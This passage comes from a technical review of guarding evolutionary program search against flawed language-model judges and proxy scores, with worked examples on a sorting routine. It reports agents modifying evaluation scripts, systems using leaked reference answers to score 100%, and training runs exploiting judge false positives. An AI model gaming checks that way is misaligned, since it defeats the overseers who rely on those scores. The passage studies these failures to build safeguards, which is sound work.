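Suppose a model assigns a 10% chance to "more", a 20% chance to "less" and a 70% chance to no real difference. Subtracting the 10% from 100% gives "less" a probability of 90% instead of 20%. If "less" turns out to be true, the measure counts it as expected, even though the model gave it only a 20% chance. More than half of the true claims were of the "less" kind, and none of them could count as surprising.

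This produced a false gain when Yang and Shi tested whether models propose better claims after seeing the results of 100 small experiments. On NAS-Bench-201, Claude Opus 5.5's measured number of surprising truths per run rose from 1.08 to 2.12. The experiments had led it to propose more claims of the "more" kind, the only kind that could earn credit. That shift accounted for 1.02 of the 1.04-point rise. When the team asked the panel for all three probabilities, the apparent gain became a loss of 0.75.

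The false gain is a measurement error, not gaming, because neither of the two methods compared here came from a search that optimised this measure. A search that uses the measure as its score directly favours "more" claims, because "less" claims can't earn credit. Yang and Shi had fixed the measure in writing before collecting data, and the false gain passed three rounds of confirmation. Writing down an analysis in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to suit the results, but it also preserves any mistake in the measure. A simple count of how many true claims of each kind could earn credit would have found this mistake before the outside audit did.

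### When designers revise their criteria

The designer's criteria can also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners as they graded language-model outputs and set up automatic checks to match their own grades. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. The researchers named this *criteria drift*. Some participants wanted new criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of failure. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model tended to produce.

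A new criterion often makes the score a better proxy for the original objective. Suppose the engineer reads the highest-graded sorting routines and finds that several are short and well named but rely on a trick that no colleague can explain. The engineer always wanted code that colleagues could understand but had not thought to tell the judge about tricks. Adding a rule against such tricks corrects that omission.

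The engineer can instead change the objective by reinterpreting it. After reading fifty heavily commented routines, the engineer may start to accept long comments as a sign of simplicity because the search keeps producing them. Changing the rubric to match would make the judge and the engineer agree more often, so the gap would seem to close, but the colleagues who have to maintain the code would be no better off.

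A change of mind can be justified even if the search prompted it. The engineer might see an unfamiliar design and realise that it is easier to modify. One way to check is to ask whether the reason for the new criterion would still hold if the search had produced completely different programs. Wahi uses a similar test for rules that an optimiser adds to a prompt, accepting a specific limit if it comes from a professional standard and rejecting it, even with identical wording, if it comes from noticing which test cases failed.

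One of Yang and Shi's revisions is clearly a correction, while another is harder to judge. The clear correction was to ask for three probabilities, which fixed how they calculated a surprising truth without changing how they defined it. The false gain also disappeared when they kept the original ratings for "more" claims and replaced only those for "less" claims, so the new wording of the question probably didn't cause the reversal.

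Yang and Shi introduced excess truth, a measure that gives more credit for less expected claims, after seeing earlier results. For the Claude models, seeing experimental results lowered the corrected count of surprising truths in three of four comparisons. It raised excess truth in three, but never significantly. The two measures capture different things, and neither is just a fixed version of the other. Excess truth even rose for GPT-6 Astra under the harness evolved to score well with a judge, although only 26% of its claims were true. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in excess truth as an improvement only if precision is at least 80% of the comparison group's.

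*PromptOps* notes that revising a judge's prompt to fix known failures can spoil verdicts that were previously right, which makes it risky to revise the prompt to match new criteria. If the designer changes how much each property matters, the change is easier to handle when the database stores the properties separately. In *Janus*, an evaluator predicted four signals from an optical component, and the researchers changed the weights on two of them from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. They applied the new weights to the existing predictions without running more simulations, and the evaluator still ranked the best of 36 new designs almost perfectly.

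The sorting engineer could do the same after deciding that speed matters less than simplicity, because both scores are in the database. But if the engineer decides that "simple" means "easy to modify", the old simplicity grades don't measure that, and the judge has to grade the programs again. The search may have already discarded some of the programs that are easiest to modify because of their grades under the old definition.

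## Safeguards that keep the score tied to the objective

A mistaken grade can make a search discard a good program, which it can't recover, or keep a bad one, whose influence is hard to undo. The most direct safeguard is to use the judge or surrogate only to choose which candidates to test, and to keep candidates based on the test results.

### Only tested programs become parents

Liu and colleagues built Janus on this rule after a surrogate misled their protein search. Janus is meant for problems where a true score, such as the result of a detailed simulation, exists but takes a lot of time or money to obtain. A language model writes both the programs the designer wants and small scoring programs, called proxy evaluators, that predict the true score. Janus evolves the two populations alongside each other.

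Like AlphaEvolve, Janus divides its programs into islands. At each step it picks an island and does one of three things:

1. Usually, the language model edits a program that has already passed through the real test. The proxy evaluators predict the new program's score and how likely it is to be valid. The program then joins a waiting list, where it can't serve as a parent.
2. At regular intervals, Janus takes the most promising program from the waiting list, runs the real test and throws away the predictions. If the program is valid, it enters the population with its real score.
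3. At other intervals, the language model writes a new proxy evaluator. Janus fits the evaluator's adjustable numbers to the real results collected so far and checks how well it picks out the best programs among them.

After each batch of real results, Janus refits the evaluators and rescores the waiting list. It also raises or lowers each evaluator's influence depending on whether the programs it recommended turn out to be improvements. Janus tracks this separately for different groups of similar programs, because an evaluator may predict some kinds well and others badly.

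The order of the waiting list depends on

*w*₁ *p* *s* + *w*₂ *p* *u* + *w*₃ *n*

where *p* is the predicted chance that the program is valid, *s* its predicted score, *u* the uncertainty of that prediction and *n* the program's distance from known programs. The last two terms send some tests to programs the evaluators know little about. All the evaluators might still underrate the same good program, so Janus occasionally sends a new program to the real test without ranking it.

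Liu and colleagues compared Janus with an ordinary search that had the same starting program and the same number of real tests. The table shows how many tests each needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement.

| Task | Ordinary search | Janus | Tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Optical component | 48 | 40 | 17% |
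| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

Janus needed 59.1% fewer tests on average and finished ahead on all five tasks, with three runs of each method per task. It did not save model calls, and it used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per test as the ordinary search.

In another version, a language model acted much like a prompted judge, predicting each program's score after reading up to 50 earlier programs and their true results. As in Janus, only tested programs could enter the population, but progress over the whole budget was worse on all five tasks, and the method used about eight times as many tokens per test. A standard statistical surrogate did worse than the ordinary search on four of the five tasks. The entry rule keeps false scores out of the population, but a poor screening method can still waste tests on the wrong programs.

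The evaluators also had to change as the search progressed. When Liu and colleagues stopped the evaluators from evolving on the optical task, the final improvement over the starting program fell from 656% to 430%.

No simulator measures simplicity, so the nearest equivalent of the real test is a rating by programmers. Janus used budgets of 70 to 200 tests on the first three tasks in the table, and a small team could rate that many routines. However, human ratings are much noisier than these simulations, so a lucky rating could still let a convoluted routine in. The judge's ranking would also determine which routines the programmers saw, except for the few sent without ranking.

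### Combining many objectives

When a real test is impractical, a designer can combine several imperfect scores and hope that their errors differ. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried this in a search for programs that solve 3-SAT puzzles. A puzzle is a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the solver must find values that satisfy every condition. Large puzzles take a long time to test, and a solver that is fast on small ones may do very badly on large ones, so the choice of score matters a lot.

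A person wrote the first objective and a language model wrote 41 more. All 42 are ordinary functions that turn test results into a score, but the same voting method could combine judges' grades:

1. Every objective ranks every solver.
2. For each pair of objectives, the system calculates the Kendall correlation between their rankings.
3. An objective's weight is its median correlation with the others, or zero if that is negative. The weight shrinks by a tenth for each round since the objective was created.
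4. A solver's overall score is the weighted average of its ranks.

Another language model, the meta-agent, reviews the objectives against the research goal and can raise or lower their weights.

The archive grew to 414 solver designs. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading design needed a median of 655,000 steps. A tuned version of the original solver had solved fewer than half of these puzzles after 25 million steps, so its median was at least 38 times higher.

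To find out how much the voting contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran more searches with different objectives. They compared the searches by *reach*, the largest puzzle size at which a solver succeeded on more than half of 100 puzzles within a fixed budget. Every search began with a reach of 453 variables.

| Objective | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert objective, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
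| Fixed expert objective, second run | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| Consensus | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| Fixed objective written by a language model | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Fixed share solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 | 62 |

The expert objective did better than consensus in one run and worse in the other. Its better run also produced the fastest solver at 2,560 variables, with a median of 497,000 steps. The original consensus campaign reached 1,810, but it merged work from several earlier searches, so it isn't directly comparable. One new run of full consensus isn't enough to tell whether voting gives better results on average or makes them more consistent.

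The evidence is better that voting corrected one particular error. The expert objective estimates performance on large puzzles from performance on smaller ones. It ranked a design tested only up to 320 variables second in the archive, and a design that had reached 1,810 variables sixth. The consensus ranked the less-tested design 172nd, because many of the other objectives rewarded solvers for the sizes they had solved.

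### When most judges share an error

Weighting objectives by agreement works only if the majority is right. Suppose five judges grade the sorting routines, and four of them overrate routines with descriptive names and tangled logic. If the fifth judge doesn't make this mistake and ranks the routines in roughly the opposite order, its median correlation with the others is negative, so its weight is zero.

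Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A group of 23 closely correlated objectives had 74% of the weight in their final archive. The meta-agent was supposed to guard against such groups, but its adjustments raised the group's share to 90%. GPT-5.2 both wrote the generated objectives and acted as the meta-agent.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effectively independent votes is

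*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. This is the reciprocal of Arbuzov's formula for averaged gradings, but with a correlation measured on a real panel.

| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
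| Relation between two sentences, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. For independent judges, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli tried established vote-weighting methods, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation of their errors to 0.456. Each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was a Claude and a Gemini model.

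Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.7 independent votes. The models are now old, and Kohli notes that correlations could differ for tasks such as code review. A panel can also make sense for an engineer who has no labelled examples and so can't tell which judge is best.

In a search, an error that all the judges share matters more than its average frequency suggests, because the search can keep producing candidates that trigger it. Disagreement is still a useful warning. On Kohli's first set, the panel was right 91% of the time when unanimous and 63% when divided. An engineer could therefore send programmers most of the routines that divide the panel, along with a random sample of those that don't, since only unanimous verdicts can reveal an error the whole panel shares.

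### Rejections a model can't overrule

Wahi argues that a judge should advise an optimisation system but not have the final say. In the resulting system, one language model drafts a change to a prompt and another, called the Teacher, reviews it. Neither can apply the change. It has to get through three stages:

1. Ordinary code checks that the change edits at most two instructions, adds at most one example, doesn't tell the system to open files or run commands, and leaves the output format intact.
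2. The Teacher judges what code can't, such as whether a new rule is general or just memorises a test case.
3. The system applies the change and reruns the training cases. It keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

The Teacher can't override the code, even to approve something the code has rejected. Separating the roles is also meant to keep agents from tampering with the evaluation. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents more freedom in early experiments, some agents modified the evaluation scripts.

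Wahi's logs record 13 changes that were rejected or reversed in about fifty rounds of optimisation on ten sets of cases. Six had the Teacher's approval but lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three added instructions to use files or commands, two added too many examples, one replaced a rubric with a placeholder, and one passed a case that should have been impossible.

The six reversals are the best evidence for the rule, because in each case a measurement contradicted a model's approval. The other seven are harder to interpret. Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder. The two rejections for extra examples happened partly because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples while the code allowed only one. Wahi also does not report a comparison run without the checks.

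The third stage also has a gap. Its fixed rule compares pass rates, but for some sets of cases a language-model judge decides what counts as a pass. A change can therefore survive by raising the judge's pass rate without improving the output. The stock phrases in Wahi's own example, which raised a judge's pass rate, would have met this test.

### Held-out and unpassable cases

To detect overfitting, Wahi sets aside some cases at the start of each run. The models that diagnose failures and draft changes never see these cases, and the system records only the overall pass rate on them. It warns when the training pass rate rises but the held-out rate doesn't.

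The largest set had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases, which Wahi considers good evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is two of 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged system often changed the result by one case. Most other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and sets with fewer than 20 cases in total had no held-out cases.

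Held-out cases can't reveal a bias in the judge if the same judge grades them. If the judge gives higher scores to outputs with certain words, adding those words will raise the pass rate on both the held-out cases and the cases used in the search.

The first unpassable case was an accident. A faulty reference answer in a contract case required the system to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No honest review would do that, but systems that had found the stored answers passed the case. On six sets of cases, runs with access to the answers all scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

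Wahi now recommends planting such cases and auditing any system that gets a perfect score. This can expose leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked. But it could miss a system that cheated on only some cases, and it doesn't detect flattery, which raises a judge's score without using the answers.

### Can a detailed checklist be enough?

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a language-model judge can replace the fitness function entirely if it checks a list of yes-or-no requirements, as in MADE, because this makes its verdicts more consistent.

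Their tests support the claim about consistency. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all variation in scores comes from differences between charts rather than between repeated gradings. For single ratings, it was 0.93 with noise added to the images and 0.90 with the judge's randomness raised. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and MADE's short runs gave the search little opportunity to exploit the judge's errors. Even in MADE, the judge's scores didn't decide everything, because the system discarded any candidate that produced nothing to evaluate, such as chart code that didn't run.

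The two positions conflict less over requirements with definite answers. If the engineer splits "simple" into smaller questions, one might be whether any loop is nested more than three levels deep, which ordinary code can check. The judge would still have to answer others, such as whether the names are accurate and whether the idea is easy to explain. Wahi's code-quality judge had trouble with questions like these, and four rewrites of its rubric did not help. A checklist may be most useful for showing the engineer which parts don't need a judge.

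Wahi concludes from those rewrites that removing a model's freedom to make a mistake works better than telling it not to, because the only clear gain came from making the judge write its rationale before its score. Wahi next proposes splitting the judge into four roles: one lists the facts, two argue for and against the code, and one decides. A confirmed memory leak would cap the robustness score at 2 out of 5. Wahi has not tested this design, and similar caps in the earlier rubric did not help, although there a single model had to both find the fault and set the score.

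### Auditing a judge before the run

An audit is a check for exploitable errors before the search begins. Lyu and colleagues separately measured the two rates that make up exposure. They gave the judge each known exploit as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often the judge accepted it. They then sampled 4,000 answers from the untrained model, about 5% of the number in a full training run, and counted how often each exploit appeared.

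The lowest exposure that led to exploitation with the first four judges was 1.92. Lyu and colleagues used this threshold to predict whether exploitation would occur in nine runs with three other judges, and were correct for eight of them. The threshold applies only to their training set-up, and on easy problems exposures as high as 9.4 led to no exploitation.

The audit can also help a designer choose a judge. xVerify, a small model trained to check answers, accepted each of the 14 exploits on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run that used it led to exploitation.

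Blocking a single exploit was much less effective. In two of the four runs that tested this, the researchers blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, but this made no difference because training had been exploiting a different pattern and continued to do so. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that training had been exploiting, and training shifted to another. The audit correctly predicted which pattern training would exploit in three of the four runs, while predictions based on the judge's false-positive rates alone were wrong in all four.

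An evolutionary search needs a larger audit because one overrated program may be enough to start a bad line of descent. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 sampled edits, its true rate could still be as high as about 7.5 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, so a search of 10,000 candidates might contain seven or eight examples. The audit also misses exploits nobody has thought of and those that become common only after selection has changed the code in the prompts.

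To audit a simplicity judge, the engineer could start with twenty clear sorting routines and make altered copies of each, some with misleading names and others with unnecessary helper functions or a clever one-line trick. The false-positive rate is the share of comparisons where the judge prefers the altered copy. The engineer would then sample a few thousand edits from the editing model and count how many make the same changes.

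### Stopping early

Stopping early means ending a search while the proxy score is still rising, ideally when true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues' curves show why this can help, but finding the peak requires a measure of true quality.

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest another safeguard: predicting when exploitation will begin. In their main runs, it began at about step 281 / exposure^1.03. For a run with an exposure of 3.33, the formula gives step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. The researchers recorded such ranges before ten later runs. In the nine where they had also named the right pattern, exploitation always began after the lower end of the range, so stopping there would have prevented it. They did not test this, and stopping so early would have cut short any genuine learning. Nobody has fitted a similar formula for evolutionary search.

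Wahi's system stops after three rounds without an improvement in the training pass rate. This saves computation but offers little protection against gaming, because a search that successfully games its judge keeps improving its score. Stopping when an independent measure levels off or falls is safer. The engineer should then check the chosen program with new raters, because the ratings of the best-rated stage are partly due to luck.

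### A design for the sorting routine

The engineer can combine several of these safeguards so that as few decisions as possible depend on the judge. No one has published a test of this exact combination, and the numbers below are only examples for a search of 10,000 candidates.

The search first checks that each routine returns every test list complete and in order, and discards any that fail. The engineer keeps a second collection of lists for checking the finalists.

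The next safeguard is a computed complexity limit, such as a cyclomatic complexity of at most 10 and no more than three levels of nesting. The engineer can set it by measuring routines that colleagues already find readable. A limit is safer here than a score because once a routine is within the limit, the search gains nothing by reducing its complexity further.

The search ranks the remaining routines by speed and treats any within 5% of the fastest so far as tied. The judge compares only tied routines, in pairs, once in each order. Its verdict counts only if it is the same both times; otherwise, the older routine stays.

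Before each comparison, ordinary code removes the comments and standardises the layout, so the search can't win ties by adding flattering comments. This follows Wahi's advice to remove a freedom instead of issuing an instruction. But the judge also can't reward helpful comments, so a programmer would need to write or check them afterwards.

Suppose the tangled routine A from the earlier example has a cyclomatic complexity of 14. The complexity limit excludes it, even if the judge would have graded it highly. Routine C is too slow to tie with B. If a new routine D is about as fast as B but has misleading names, the judge might wrongly prefer it to B. The engineer would then have a routine with bad names, but it would still be correct, fast and within the complexity limit.

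After every 1,000 candidates, several programmers compare recent winners with winners from the previous check. They see the routines in random order, without grades or dates, and choose the one that is easier to understand. With 40 comparisons, each of a different pair, the engineer could set these rules in advance:

- If the newer routine wins at least 26 times, the judge stays in use. This would happen about 4% of the time if there were no real difference, and about 80% of the time if programmers truly preferred the newer routines in 70% of pairs.
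- If it wins 14 times or fewer, the search stops and the engineer returns to the earlier routines.
- Anything in between is inconclusive, and the search can continue on speed alone until the next check.

Ten checks would take 400 comparisons, or about 13 hours of programmers' time at two minutes per comparison. The results must not feed into the search's scores, or they would no longer be an independent measure.

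After the search, the engineer can delete each part of the best routine in turn and rerun the tests to see which parts it needs. The 3-SAT search, for example, had no penalty for complexity, and its leading solver had 19 adjustable parameters, compared with seven in the original. When Zhang and colleagues removed either of two components from the solver's new mechanism, the solver's reach stayed the same, but it needed 15% to 19% more steps on the largest puzzles in that test.

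Each part of the design still leaves some errors:

| Part of the design | Errors that remain |
|---|---|
| Correctness tests | A wrong expected answer can reject good routines and reward bad ones |
| Complexity limit | Compact tricks like the `days` function can pass |
| Speed margin | A wrong tie-break can cost up to 5% of speed |
| Judge as tie-breaker | Misleading names can win ties, and good routines can disappear without anyone seeing them |
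| Blind comparisons | Problems can develop between checks, and programmers may share the judge's preferences |

The blind comparisons also measure only how easily a programmer can understand a routine by reading it. If the engineer wants code that is easy to modify, the programmers should instead make a small change to each routine, such as sorting from largest to smallest, while the engineer records how long the change takes and whether the routine still works.
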